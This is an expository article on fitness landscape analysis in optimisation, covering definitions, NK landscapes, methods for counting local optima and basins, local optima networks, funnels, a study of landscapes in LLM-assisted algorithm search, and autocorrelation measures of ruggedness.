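# Fitness landscape analysis: measuring modality, ruggedness, neutrality and searchability

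## Fitness landscapes and the four properties to be measured

Fitness landscape analysis is a family of methods for describing an optimisation problem by the shape of its search space. An optimisation problem has a set of candidate solutions and a fitness function, which gives each solution a number for its quality. The task is to find a solution with the highest or lowest number, depending on the problem. A fitness landscape adds a rule that defines which solutions are neighbours. This rule lets researchers describe peaks, slopes and flat areas, and study how a step-by-step search will perform on them. Most of the methods come from evolutionary computation, which builds search algorithms modelled on mutation and natural selection. They were first used on bit strings, and researchers later extended them to continuous variables and neural network training.

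### Wright's picture

The American geneticist Sewall Wright presented the idea of a fitness landscape in 1932, at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York. Gavrilets recounts in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity* that Wright had published a long mathematical theory of evolution the year before and used the congress paper to try to explain it in nontechnical terms. Wright drew two kinds of diagram, both reproduced in *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2015). The first is a network in which each node is a genotype, or particular combination of gene variants, and a line joins two genotypes that differ in a single gene. Wright drew such networks for two to five genes. The second, which became famous, is a contour map on which height stands for fitness, so good combinations of genes form hills and poor ones form valleys.

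Wright's map leaves out nearly everything in the network. He put the number of possible gene combinations at around 10^1000, and the map has only two dimensions while the network has thousands. The map's axes have no labels or units; Dietrich and Skipper believe that no metric was available for a space reduced so drastically. Wright had meant the map as an aid to intuition, and in 1988 he wrote that such a representation "is useless for mathematical purposes" (quoted in Malan and Engelbrecht, 2013, *A survey of techniques for characterising fitness landscapes*).

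The landscape metaphor can mislead intuition. In a 1931 letter, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher objected that stable peaks should become rarer as the number of dimensions grows, and that a single peak with ridges running along it was likelier than a range of hills. A point is a peak only if every direction leads down, and each added direction is another possible way up. Wright was not persuaded. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, observes that Wright still saw no need to alter his diagrams in 1988, and that within a decade Gavrilets had shown that evolution works so differently in high-dimensional landscapes that the problem of getting from one peak to another may vanish. Optimisation problems also tend to have many dimensions, so their landscapes too have to be measured rather than judged from a picture.

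### The formal definition

The mathematical theory grew from something much closer to Wright's network than to his map. Stadler, in *Fitness Landscapes*, builds a landscape from three ingredients:

1. a set X of configurations, which are the candidate solutions;
2. a structure on X that settles which solutions are neighbours, or how far apart any two of them are;
3. a fitness function f, which assigns a real number to every member of X.

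In *Fitness Landscape Analysis of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Bosman (2019) gives the second ingredient as a distance d and defines the neighbours of a solution x as all solutions within some radius ε of it. For bit strings, the usual distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. With a radius of 1, a string of N bits has N neighbours besides itself. For vectors of real numbers, the usual distance is Euclidean, and every point has infinitely many neighbours, which causes problems later.

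Stadler leaves the second ingredient vague on purpose. The same definition then covers delivery tours, where a neighbour might be the tour with two cities swapped, and evolutionary trees, where it might be the tree with two branches exchanged. Nor does it matter whether high or low values are good, since replacing f by −f turns every peak into a pit. Stadler does set one limit: he would keep the word "landscape" for cases where fitness belongs to the solution itself and stays constant, at least approximately. If a solution's fitness depends on what else is in the population, the ground shifts under the search. (Neural network training strains this condition, because the same weights can give a different loss on a different batch of data.)

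### One function, many landscapes

In *One Operator, One Landscape*, Jones complained that people in evolutionary computation used the word "landscape" freely but seldom defined it, perhaps because the imagery is so easy to grasp. His own model, which he worked out in his doctoral dissertation (Jones, 1995), is a directed graph. Each node is a solution labelled with its fitness. A search operator is whatever an algorithm does to get from one solution to the next, such as flipping one bit. An edge runs from one node to another if a single application of the operator can produce the second solution from the first, and the edge is labelled with the probability of that step.

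Each operator therefore has its own landscape. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of solutions and makes new ones by mutation, which alters a single string, and by crossover, which combines two, so it works on at least two landscapes at once. Because crossover needs two parents, each node in its graph can represent a pair of strings.

A two-bit function shows how much a fitness landscape depends on the operator. Let f(00) = 2, f(01) = f(10) = 1 and f(11) = 3, where higher values are better.

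If the operator flips one bit, the four strings form a square. Both neighbours of 00 have fitness 1, so 00 is a peak, and a hill climber that starts there never finds 11. If the operator may flip one bit or both, every string is a neighbour of every other, so 11 is one step from 00 and is the only peak. If the operator always flips both bits, the space splits into two separate pieces, 00 with 11 and 01 with 10, so a search that starts at 01 cannot reach 11.

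The function is the same in all three cases, so "this problem has two peaks" is incomplete unless the neighbourhood is named. (A constant function is the exception, since it is flat under any operator.) Malan and Engelbrecht conclude that a landscape belongs to the encoding, the fitness function and the neighbourhood together, not to the problem alone. Many studies do not state the neighbourhood and assume Hamming or Euclidean distance. This is a reasonable default, but a measurement made with single-bit flips may have little relevance to an algorithm that moves in some other way.

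### The vocabulary and the four properties

A local optimum is a solution x with no better neighbour. When f is maximised, this means f(x) ≥ f(y) for every neighbour y of x. Stadler uses this definition with the inequality reversed, because he minimises f. Bosman requires strict inequality and treats the weaker condition as the mark of a plateau. The two definitions agree unless neighbours have equal fitness. On a completely flat landscape, every solution is a local optimum under the weak definition and none is under the strict one. Malan and Engelbrecht cite a third convention, due to Horn and Goldberg, which counts a connected region of equal fitness as a single optimum if it is fitter than all the solutions around it. Comparing published counts of optima therefore requires knowing which convention each count uses.

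The basin of attraction of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which a given local search ends there. The usual local search is steepest ascent, which moves to the fittest neighbour and stops when no neighbour is fitter than the current solution. If two neighbours tie for fittest, the search can move to either, and the basin becomes ambiguous. Stadler calls how to define basins in full generality an open question.

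A plateau is a set of solutions with equal fitness, connected by steps between neighbours within the set. A random walk starts at some solution and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, regardless of fitness, while the analyst records the fitness at each step. On bit strings with single flips, every solution has the same number of neighbours, so a long walk visits all solutions equally often. Where the numbers differ, a long walk visits each solution in proportion to its number of neighbours.

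Modality is the number of local optima, together with the sizes and arrangement of their basins. Ruggedness is how abruptly and irregularly fitness changes between nearby solutions; its standard measures use correlation or entropy along a random walk. Neutrality is the extent to which neighbours have equal or nearly equal fitness. A landscape can be highly neutral without being flat if a substantial fraction of neighbouring pairs tie. Searchability is how readily a given search process can move from a solution to a better one. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this evolvability, but Malan and Engelbrecht chose "searchability" because the idea applies to any search. The first three properties can be defined once a neighbourhood is chosen, but searchability also requires specifying the search process.

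The properties overlap, and some authors hardly separate them. Malan and Engelbrecht describe ruggedness as the number and distribution of local optima, and Stadler reports Richard Palmer's proposal to call a landscape rugged when its number of local optima grows exponentially with problem size. Both definitions make ruggedness the same thing as modality. There is some reason to keep the two separate, since a row of solutions with fitness 1, 2, 50, 51 and 100 has a single peak but very uneven steps. Neutrality also affects modality, because ties merge what would have been separate optima into plateaus or open a level path off a peak, and searchability depends on all three properties.

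Researchers also classify the properties differently. Bosman groups ruggedness and neutrality under "structure" because both describe how much fitness varies across the landscape. Her other headings are modality, searchability and separability, which is the degree to which each variable can be optimised on its own. Malan and Engelbrecht list eleven features. Three of them depend only on the fitness function and not on a neighbourhood: noise, the distribution of fitness values, and epistasis, a term from genetics for the dependence of one variable's effect on the values of others. (Epistasis is absent when fitness is a sum of separate terms, one for each variable, but present when it is a product, because one low factor can keep the whole product low.) The list also includes deception, where fitness leads the search away from the best solution, and symmetry. An example of symmetry is a problem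 in which swapping the 0s and 1s in a string never changes its fitness, so optima come in pairs. Vassilev and colleagues claim that ruggedness, smoothness and neutrality are enough to characterise a landscape fully. Malan and Engelbrecht accept that this may be right but keep their longer list because a problem can look different through each feature.

### A three-bit landscape

The eight three-bit strings make a landscape small enough to check by hand. In the example below, fitness is maximised, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. The last column lists the neighbours reached by flipping the first, second or third bit, in that order, with their fitness in brackets.

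| String | Fitness | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 4 | 100 (3), 010 (2), 001 (2) |
| 001 | 2 | 101 (3), 011 (2), 000 (4) |
| 010 | 2 | 110 (3), 000 (4), 011 (2) |
| 011 | 2 | 111 (6), 001 (2), 010 (2) |
| 100 | 3 | 000 (4), 110 (3), 101 (3) |
| 101 | 3 | 001 (2), 111 (6), 100 (3) |
| 110 | 3 | 010 (2), 100 (3), 111 (6) |
| 111 | 6 | 011 (2), 101 (3), 110 (3) |

The strings are the corners of a cube and the single-bit flips are its twelve edges. If the cube stands on the corner 000, then 111 is at the top, three edges away. Between them are two layers of three corners each, the lower with the strings that have one 1 and the upper with the strings that have two. In both layers, a string's fitness is 3 if its first bit is 1 and 2 if it is 0.

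### The NK model

Real problems come with whatever ruggedness they happen to have. To study ruggedness itself one wants a supply of landscapes in which it can be turned up and down, and the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model for this purpose. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, sets it out as follows. A solution is a string of N bits. Each bit i makes a contribution fᵢ to fitness, and the contribution depends on the bit itself and on K other bits, where K lies between 0 and N − 1. Fitness is the average:

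F(x) = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

The values come from tables, one for each bit. A bit's table has 2^(K+1) entries, one for every setting of the bit itself and the K other bits that matter to it, and each entry is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The K other bits may be the nearest ones along the string, with the string wrapping round at its ends, or they may be chosen at random.

With K = 0 and N = 3, each table has two entries, one for a bit value of 0 and one for 1. Say these are 0.2 and 0.7 for the first bit, 0.9 and 0.4 for the second, and 0.1 and 0.6 for the third. The string 101 scores (0.7 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.73. Flipping its second bit replaces 0.9 with 0.4 and leaves the other two values unchanged. Each bit therefore has a setting that is better whatever the other bits are. Any string with a bit in its worse setting can be improved by flipping that bit, so the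 only peak is the string with every bit in its better setting, here 101. Every improving flip brings the string one step nearer to the peak, and from a random start the climb takes N/2 steps on average.

At K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every bit. In the three-bit case, each table has eight entries, one per string. The string 101 takes its three contributions from the entries for 101, and its neighbour 111 takes them from the entries for 111. No two strings share an entry, so knowing a string's fitness does not help predict the fitness of its neighbours.

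Between these extremes, a flip changes K + 1 of the N contributions on average, so neighbours have less similar fitness as K grows. Separate peaks arise from conflicts between bits. A flip may raise the bit's own contribution but lower those of other bits that depend on it, and the best setting for one bit can change when another flips.

The model has limits as a test bed. Its table entries are random real numbers, so exact ties practically never occur and the basic version has no neutrality to study. K alone does not determine how hard a problem is. Altenberg reports that when each bit depends on its nearest neighbours, an algorithm can find the best string in a number of steps proportional to 2^K × N. With randomly chosen dependencies, the problem is NP-complete already at K = 2, so no known method solves every case quickly. Simple hill climbs behave much the same with both kinds of dependency.

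### Estimating a landscape from samples

A measure is exact if it uses every solution in the space. This is possible for the three-bit cube, but a string of 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about forty trillion years. Even storing an NK landscape can take a lot of memory. With N = 32 and K = 22, the tables alone fill a gigabyte. Continuous spaces are infinite in principle and, as Bosman points out, still far too large to enumerate after a computer has rounded every number to finite precision. So although many measures are defined over the whole space, in practice people estimate them from a sample.

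The simplest sample is a set of solutions drawn independently at random. It fairly represents how common each level of fitness is, but two solutions drawn this way are almost never neighbours, so the sample doesn't show how fitness changes from one step to the next. A random walk does show this, because each solution in it is a neighbour of the last. However, its successive fitness values are not independent, and a short walk may describe only the region where it started.

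An estimate based on a sample of solutions can miss the best ones. Consider a function on 100-bit strings that is 1 for a single string and 0 for all others. A million random strings have less than one chance in 10^23 of including that string. Every measure computed from such a sample would indicate a flat landscape, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. This is an extreme case, but good solutions are rare in most problems worth studying. Malan (2021), in *A Survey of Advances in Landscape Analysis for Optimisation*, reports evidence that the sampling strategy also affects the results, that some measures are highly volatile, and that the sample size may have to grow more with the number of local optima than with the number of dimensions.

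One remedy is to use fitness to guide the sampling. An adaptive walk picks a random neighbour and moves there only if it is fitter, so it climbs towards the regions that a random walk tends to miss. A full optimisation algorithm can also generate the sample, but Bosman warns that if the algorithm fails to reach the good regions, the measurements will miss them too.

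## Modality: counting local optima and mapping their basins

The three-bit landscape is small enough to count its local optima exactly. Only two strings, 000 and 111, have no better neighbour. Neither ties with a neighbour, so the strict and weak definitions of a local optimum give the same count.

Steepest ascent gives each peak a basin of four strings. From 001, 010 and 100 the fittest neighbour is 000, and from 011, 101 and 110 it is 111. A climb from a random string therefore finds the global optimum half the time. If the search instead moves to a randomly chosen better neighbour, the two optima stay the same but their basins change. From 001 the search goes to 000 or 101 with equal probability, and from 101 it can move only to 111. The same holds for 010, with 110 in place of 101. On average, three of the eight starts now end at 000 and five at 111.

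### Expected counts on NK landscapes

At K = N − 1 every string of an NK landscape has its own independent random fitness, and the expected number of peaks follows from a short argument. Take one string and its N neighbours. These are N + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the largest, so the string is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N strings, and the expected number of peaks is

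2^N / (N + 1)

Two neighbours cannot both be peaks, so the events are not independent, but the expected number of peaks is still the sum of their probabilities. The formula gives 2 peaks for N = 3 and about 93 (1,024/11) for N = 10.

At K = 0 there is a single peak. Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014), in *Local Optima Networks*, counted every optimum of landscapes with N = 18, the largest size they could enumerate. Over 30 landscapes for each K, the average number of optima was 43 at K = 2, 1,669 at K = 8 and 13,801 at K = 17, where the formula predicts 13,797.

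For some kinds of landscape, the expected number of peaks is a poor guide to the number in a single instance. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, simulated 1,000 landscapes with N = 96 and K = 1, where each bit's fitness contribution also depends on the next bit along the string. The number of peaks ranged from 128 to about 32 million. The paper traces this spread to bits that have a better setting whatever the neighbouring bits are. These bits divide the string into segments that can be optimised separately. Any peak of one segment can combine with any peak of another, so the total number of peaks is the product of the segments' counts, and a few extra peaks in several segments multiply it many times over.

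Exact counting is still practical for a million solutions. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) presents software that draws an arrow from each genetic sequence to every fitter neighbour, so a local optimum is a sequence with no outgoing arrow. The program generates each sequence's possible neighbours directly instead of comparing all pairs. It built a landscape of a million sequences in 20 seconds, while two older programs took more than three hours and more than five hours. It reports the fraction of solutions that are local optima, which is 0.25 for the three-bit cube. The method needs fairly complete data, since a sequence can look like a local optimum because nobody measured its fitter neighbour.

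### Estimating the count when enumeration is impossible

The simplest way to estimate the number of local optima is to sample solutions independently at random, check whether each one is a local optimum by evaluating its neighbours, and multiply the proportion of optima by the size of the space. On a ten-bit NK landscape with K = 9, a sample of 110 strings should include about ten local optima. The estimate is unbiased, but the sample can miss rare optima, and the method doesn't measure basins.

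Running local search from many random starts helps both to count local optima and to map their basins. The share of runs that end at an optimum estimates the relative size of its basin. The number of optima that no run has reached has to be inferred from how often different runs end at the same one. If 1,000 runs all end at the same 20 optima, there are probably few others with sizeable basins, but if they end at 1,000 different optima, there are probably many more.

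Josselin Garnier and Leila Kallel turned this idea into a statistical procedure in 2002. Albrecht, Lane and Steinhöfel, in *Analysis of Local Search Landscapes for k-SAT Instances*, set it out and tested it. It has four steps:

1. Draw M solutions at random and run steepest ascent from each.
2. For each j, count the optima that exactly j runs reached. Call this number βⱼ.
3. Assume that the relative basin sizes behave like ν independent random numbers from a gamma distribution, divided by their sum. Here ν is the unknown number of optima, and a parameter γ controls how unequal the basins are. A large γ makes them nearly equal, and a small γ gives a few huge basins and many tiny ones.
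4. Find the values of ν and γ for which the expected counts come closest to the observed ones.

Under the assumption in step 3, the expected number of optima that exactly j runs reach is

E[βⱼ] = ν · C(M, j) · Γ(γ + j)/Γ(γ) · Γ(νγ)/Γ((ν − 1)γ) · Γ((ν − 1)γ + M − j)/Γ(νγ + M)

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of M, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The fit in step 4 minimises the sum of (βⱼ − E[βⱼ])²/E[βⱼ] over all j from 1 to M.

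Setting j = 0 gives the expected number of optima that every run misses. For a given number of runs, this number rises as the basins become more unequal in size. With 100 optima and 100 runs, it is about 37 if the basins are all equal, about 50 if γ = 1, and about 78 if γ = 0.1.

Small basins are easy to miss. A random start lands in a basin with probability α, the fraction of the space the basin covers, so M random starts all miss it with probability (1 − α)^M. If a basin covers a thousandth of the space, 1,000 starts all miss it about 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 3,000 starts. If it covers a millionth, a 95% chance takes about three million starts, and the global optimum's basin can be that small.

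Albrecht and colleagues compared the estimates with exhaustive counts on random logic problems of 18 and 20 variables, where fitness is the number of clauses an assignment of true and false values satisfies. The estimates were typically about 10% too high and always within 15%. This is weaker support than it appears, because the fitting procedure searched only for values of M/ν within 20% of the true one, so a large error was impossible. The fitted γ was also 0.10 in every case, within a range that Garnier and Kallel considered critical for the method.

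The jackknife is an alternative that makes no assumption about basin sizes. From M runs, it estimates the number of optima as β + β₁(M − 1)/M, where β is the number of different optima found and β₁ the number found exactly once. If 1,000 runs end at 1,000 different peaks, the estimate is 1,999, whether the landscape has ten thousand peaks or 10^28. *Simple Random Sampling Estimation of the Number of Local Optima* (Alyahya and Rowe, 2016) reports such underestimates on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. As the number of items grew, the runs soon stopped reaching the same optima, and the jackknife estimate fell far below the true count. Plain random sampling stayed accurate as long as optima were common. Alyahya and Rowe recommend trying random sampling first and using the jackknife as a lower bound where sampled optima are scarce.

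### Local optima networks

Two landscapes can have the same number of optima but very different routes between them. A local optima network represents these routes. The idea comes from chemical physics, where researchers had drawn networks of molecules' stable states, and *The Connectivity of NK Landscapes' Basins* (2008) applied it to NK landscapes. Each node is a local optimum, found by running steepest ascent from every solution. The edges can be defined in two ways, both of which give them directions and weights.

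A basin-transition edge measures how easily a random step leads from one basin into another. Let bᵢ be the basin of optimum i, with |bᵢ| solutions. For each solution s in bᵢ, find the probability p(s → bⱼ) that a random neighbour of s lies in bⱼ, and then average:

wᵢⱼ = (1/|bᵢ|) · Σ p(s → bⱼ), summed over all s in bᵢ

On the three-bit cube, all three neighbours of 000 are in its basin, so the probability of moving from 000 to the basin of 111 is 0. Each of the other three members of 000's basin has two of its three neighbours in the basin of 111, so its probability is 2/3. The weight from 000 to 111 is the average, (0 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3)/4 = 1/2.

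An escape edge starts from the optimum itself. The analyst takes every solution within D steps of optimum i, runs steepest ascent from each, and counts how many end at optimum j. From 000 with D = 1, all four solutions lead back to 000, so there is no edge to 111. With D = 2, three of the seven solutions lead to 111, so the edge has a weight of 3, or 3/7 as a proportion. Escape edges take less computation because the analyst does not have to map every basin in full.

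The table gives averages from Ochoa and colleagues' landscapes with N = 18. Density is the percentage of possible edges that exist. Path length is the total length of the shortest route to the global optimum, where each edge has length 1/wᵢⱼ, which approximates the number of random steps needed to cross it.

| K | Optima | Density, basin-transition (%) | Density, escape, D = 1 (%) | Path length, basin-transition | Path length, escape, D = 1 |
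|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 74.2 | 8.3 | 21.2 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 221 | 54.1 | 1.5 | 41.7 | 19.2 |
| 8 | 1,669 | 12.7 | 0.23 | 110.1 | 24.0 |
| 12 | 5,270 | 3.2 | 0.09 | 185.1 | 30.3 |
| 17 | 13,801 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 214.3 | 55.7 |

As K rises, the networks become sparser and the global optimum gets further away. In the enumeration, fitter optima have larger basins, with a rank correlation above 0.8 at every K. This helps a hill climber, but the share of the space in the global optimum's basin shrinks roughly exponentially as K grows. On average, less than 1% of a basin's solutions are interior, meaning that all their neighbours belong to the same basin.

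Ochoa and colleagues used iterated local search to test whether these features matter to a search. The algorithm climbs to a peak, flips two bits, climbs again and keeps the result if it is better. A regression on the network measures accounted for about 85% of the variance in expected running time. The practical value is limited for now because they built the networks by enumerating all 262,144 strings, which is more work than solving the problem.

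Networks can also reveal clusters of optima. In the quadratic assignment problem, the task is to place facilities at locations so that heavy traffic travels short distances. Ochoa and colleagues compared instances with uniformly random distances and flows to instances built to resemble practical ones. At size 9 the uniform instances averaged 137 optima and the realistic ones about 13. The realistic instances also had optima in well-separated groups, and Ochoa and colleagues suggest that a search there may need larger jumps to leave a group of poor solutions. (A version of the model in *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (2011) handles plateaus.)

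*Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) reviews ways to draw local optima and their basins. A network drawing shows connections well, with larger circles for larger basins, but the number of optima and their spread over the space are hard to see. A hinged bitstring map makes the number and spread easier to see, but connections harder. It splits each string into two halves and reads them as binary numbers, which become the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a dot, so 0110 goes to the point (1, 2). Colour shows fitness, and outlines mark the optima. However, neighbours may land far apart, and the map becomes cluttered as strings get longer. A search trajectory network shows the solutions that several algorithms visit and highlights those they share, but it shows little about distances between optima. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel conclude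 that no single picture is enough and recommend combining them, for example side by side.

### Funnels

A funnel is a large-scale slope made up of many local optima that improve towards a common centre. Malan and Engelbrecht illustrate this with two standard test functions of a continuous variable, both minimised.

In one dimension, the Rastrigin function is f(x) = 10 + x² − 10 cos(2πx). The cosine makes a dip near every whole number, and the x² term makes the dips higher the further they are from zero. The function has eleven minima between −5.12 and 5.12, with values of about 0 at the centre and about 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 on each side. Any search that can step from one dip to the next finds lower values by moving towards zero, so the landscape has one funnel. The ten-dimensional version has 11^10 minima, about 26 billion, but still has one funnel.

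Schwefel's function 2.26 is f(x) = −x sin(√|x|), usually between −500 and 500. Its minima are shallow near zero and get deeper in both directions. The best is at x ≈ 421, with a value of about −419, and the second best is far away at x ≈ −303, with a value of about −301. A search that has followed the improving dips to −303 would have to cross a series of worse ones to reach the best. The function has fewer minima than Rastrigin over its usual range, but they form several funnels. Malan and Engelbrecht note that the exact number depends on how one defines a funnel. (For continuous problems, the dispersion metric tests for funnels by measuring how spread out the good solutions are.)

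Discrete landscapes can have the same structure, often called a "big valley", or a "central massif" when fitness is maximised. In one NK landscape with N = 256 and K = 1, Durrett and Limic counted about 70 trillion peaks. Two random strings of this length differ in 128 bits on average, but a typical peak was only 40 to 75 bits from the global optimum, and none was more than 120 away. The independent segments explain this too, because a peak close to the maximum fitness must have the best solution in nearly every segment and so must resemble the global optimum. A big valley can also split into several funnels near the best solutions. Ochoa and colleagues cite evidence of this in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities.

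### Do more optima make a problem harder?

Local search stops at the first peak it reaches, so more peaks may make a problem harder. In Ochoa and colleagues' experiments on NK landscapes, the number of optima and the running times both rose steadily with K. But raising K also shrinks the global optimum's basin and lengthens the paths to it, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of the number of optima. Jeffrey Horn and David Goldberg built problems that separate modality from difficulty.

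One kind has a single optimum and is still hard to climb. Horn, Goldberg and Deb (1994), in *Long path problems*, showed that the path to the top can be too long to follow in practice. Rudolph, in *How Mutation and Selection Solve Long Path Problems in Polynomial Expected Time*, describes the construction. Start with the one-bit path 0, 1. To add two bits, put 00 in front of every string on the path. Then write the path in reverse with 11 in front of every string, and join the two halves with a bridge, which is the last string of the old path with 01 in front. The three-bit path is

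000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110

Each string on the path differs from the next in one bit, and fitness rises along the path. All other strings are less fit than those on the path, and their fitness rises as they lose 1s, which leads the search towards the start. Each round of the construction doubles the number of strings on the path and adds one, so with 199-bit strings, the path has about 1.9 × 10^30 of them. A hill climber that starts at the beginning and flips one bit at a time keeps improving but will never reach the end in practice.

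However, the difficulty depends on the operator. Flipping the first two bits of 000 gives 110, the global optimum, and the same shortcut exists at every length. Rudolph proved that an algorithm that flips each of n bits with probability 1/n reaches the global optimum in polynomial expected time. He also described versions in which each shortcut needs more simultaneous flips. For some of these, neither of his upper bounds is polynomial, and he left their difficulty open.

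The opposite example has as many peaks as possible but is easy for a genetic algorithm. Malan and Engelbrecht report that Horn and Goldberg obtained it by adding bumps to a function that counts the 1s in a string. A simple version adds 2 to the count whenever it is even, which makes every string with an even number of 1s better than all its neighbours. On ten bits this makes 512 peaks, half of all strings and the most possible when no two peaks are neighbours. A random NK landscape of the same size has only about 93, but its fitness values contain no information about where the highest one is. On the bumpy function, a hill climber that flips one bit at a time gets stuck almost immediately, while one that can flip two climbs steadily to the string of all 1s.

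According to Malan and Engelbrecht's survey, Kallel and colleagues also found that multiple optima are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem difficult for hill climbers and genetic algorithms. The sizes and depths of the basins may matter more. A basin's depth is how much fitness a search must lose to leave it for a better one. On the three-bit cube, the best route from 000 to 111 passes through strings of fitness 3, so the depth at 000 is 1.

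Other studies in the survey support this view. Rana found that the number of optima did not always affect a genetic algorithm, but that very fit local optima were a problem, particularly when they had large basins. Kinnear found that basin depth correlated well with difficulty in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. For particle swarm optimisation, in which moving points share information about the best positions found, Xin and colleagues concluded that the relative sizes of the local and global basins were the main source of deception. Counting optima doesn't measure how likely a search is to be caught by the wrong peaks or how hard they are to leave.

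### Algorithms written by language models

Counting optima is harder still when the search space has no natural neighbourhood. In one recent kind of search, each solution is a computer program, and a large language model (a system trained to generate text and code) writes new programs from existing ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such searches in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, using six tasks and six models, including GPT-4o-Mini and DeepSeek-V3. Four tasks were to find rules for packing and routing problems, one was to get a simulated car up a hill, and one was to find a formula for bacterial growth. Each run kept a population of 20 programs and evaluated up to 2,000.

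Programs have no obvious distance between them, so Liu and colleagues defined neighbours by descent. Each node of their graph is a program from the run, and an edge joins a parent to any program the model wrote from it. Each edge's weight is the number of times that step occurred. On the travelling salesman task, the average number of edges per node ranged from 2.15 for DeepSeek-Chat to 4.76 for Qwen-Turbo. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are neighbours of each other, ranged from 0.0018 for DeepSeek-Chat to 0.0228 for GLM-3-Turbo.

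Liu and colleagues describe the landscapes as highly multimodal and rugged, especially on the packing and routing tasks, with no clear funnel. On most of the packing and routing tasks, about 80% of programs scored in the best fifth of the range. On the growth formula, 98% scored far from the best, probably because a small change to a formula can alter its predictions drastically. The car task had many poor programs, a few very good ones and almost none in between.

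The scores are direct measurements, but the evidence for many optima is weaker. Unlike a local optima network, the graph includes every program in the run, and Liu and colleagues did not enumerate the neighbours of any of them. A program with no better offspring may be a local optimum, or the model may have made too few attempts to improve it. The graph also depends on the model, the prompts and the population size, so a sparse graph may reflect how the search sampled the space. Distinguishing these explanations would require generating many more offspring from the same parent programs.

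## Ruggedness: correlation and entropy along a random walk

Estimating ruggedness takes less work than counting local optima, because it needs only the fitness values along a random walk. Researchers mostly summarise these values with either autocorrelation, which measures how well one fitness value predicts later ones, or information content, which measures how varied the pattern of rises, falls and flat steps is.

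Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, note that ruggedness has no agreed quantitative definition. They call a landscape rugged if the effects of mutations are not additive, particularly if a mutation helps in some genetic backgrounds and harms in others, or if the landscape has several peaks. In early comparisons on small, experimentally measured landscapes, different measures of ruggedness generally agreed, but on other landscapes autocorrelation and information content can give very different results.

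### Autocorrelation and correlation length

Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*, treated the fitness values along a random walk as a time series. If the values are f₁, f₂, …, fₙ and their mean is f̄, the autocorrelation at a separation of s steps is

ρ(s) = Σ (fₜ − f̄)(fₜ₊ₛ − f̄) / Σ (fₜ − f̄)²

The sum in the numerator runs from t = 1 to n − s, and the sum in the denominator runs from t = 1 to n. If ρ(1) is close to 1, neighbours have similar fitness. If it is 0, a solution's fitness does not help predict its neighbour's. If it is negative, solutions with above-average fitness tend to have neighbours with below-average fitness.

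On many landscapes the autocorrelation shrinks by about the same factor at every step, so ρ(s) = ρ(1)^s. The correlation length is then

τ = −1/ln ρ(1)

The correlation length is the number of steps in the random walk after which the correlation has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%. A shorter correlation length indicates a more rugged landscape.

The value of ρ(1) also indicates how likely a hill climber is to find an improvement. Suppose fitness follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the current solution has fitness x. Weinberger gives the expected fitness of a neighbour as μ + ρ(1)(x − μ), with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ(1)²). If the current solution is two standard deviations above the mean and has 20 neighbours, on average about 6.5 of them are fitter when ρ(1) is 0.9. This average falls to about 2.5 when ρ(1) is 0.5 and to less than 0.5 when ρ(1) is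 0.

### What the method assumes

The walk's steps must not depend on fitness, and the walk must be able to reach every solution. A walk that is biased towards fitter neighbours spends more time in regions of high fitness, so its autocorrelation reflects both the landscape and the search.

A second assumption is statistical isotropy, meaning that the fitness values along a walk have the same statistical properties wherever it starts. A landscape that is nearly flat in one half and jagged in the other violates this assumption, and even a long walk across it gives an average that describes neither half.

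The correlation length also assumes exponential decay. Weinberger justified this with a theorem that the autocorrelation of a time series must decay exponentially if its values are jointly normal and each depends on the past only through the value before it. Fitness along a random walk comes close to meeting these conditions on many landscapes, because each value is roughly a fraction of the previous one plus a small random change. It doesn't meet them exactly, since a walk sometimes retraces its steps. On a self-similar landscape, where small regions look statistically like the whole, the correlation falls as a power of s instead, so no single length describes it.

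Stadler defines the correlation length differently, as ℓ = ρ(0) + ρ(1) + ρ(2) + …, which does not require exponential decay. If the decay is exponential, ℓ equals 1/(1 − ρ(1)). For ρ(1) = 0.9 this gives 10, close to the 9.5 from the logarithmic formula. But as ρ(1) approaches 0, Stadler's ℓ approaches 1 while the logarithmic formula approaches 0. Comparing published correlation lengths therefore requires knowing which definition each study used.

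### Correlation on NK landscapes

For NK landscapes, ρ(1) follows from counting how many fitness contributions a single flip changes. Let each table entry have variance σ². A string's fitness is the average of N independent contributions, so its variance is σ²/N. Flipping one bit replaces K + 1 contributions on average with new independent values and leaves the other N − K − 1 as they were. Only the unchanged contributions make neighbours alike, and each adds σ²/N² to their covariance. Therefore

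ρ(1) = [(N − K − 1)σ²/N²] / (σ²/N) = 1 − (K + 1)/N

For N = 20, the correlation is 0.9 when K = 1, 0.5 when K = 9, and 0 when K = 19. The correlation length is about 9.5 when K = 1 and about 1.4 when K = 9.

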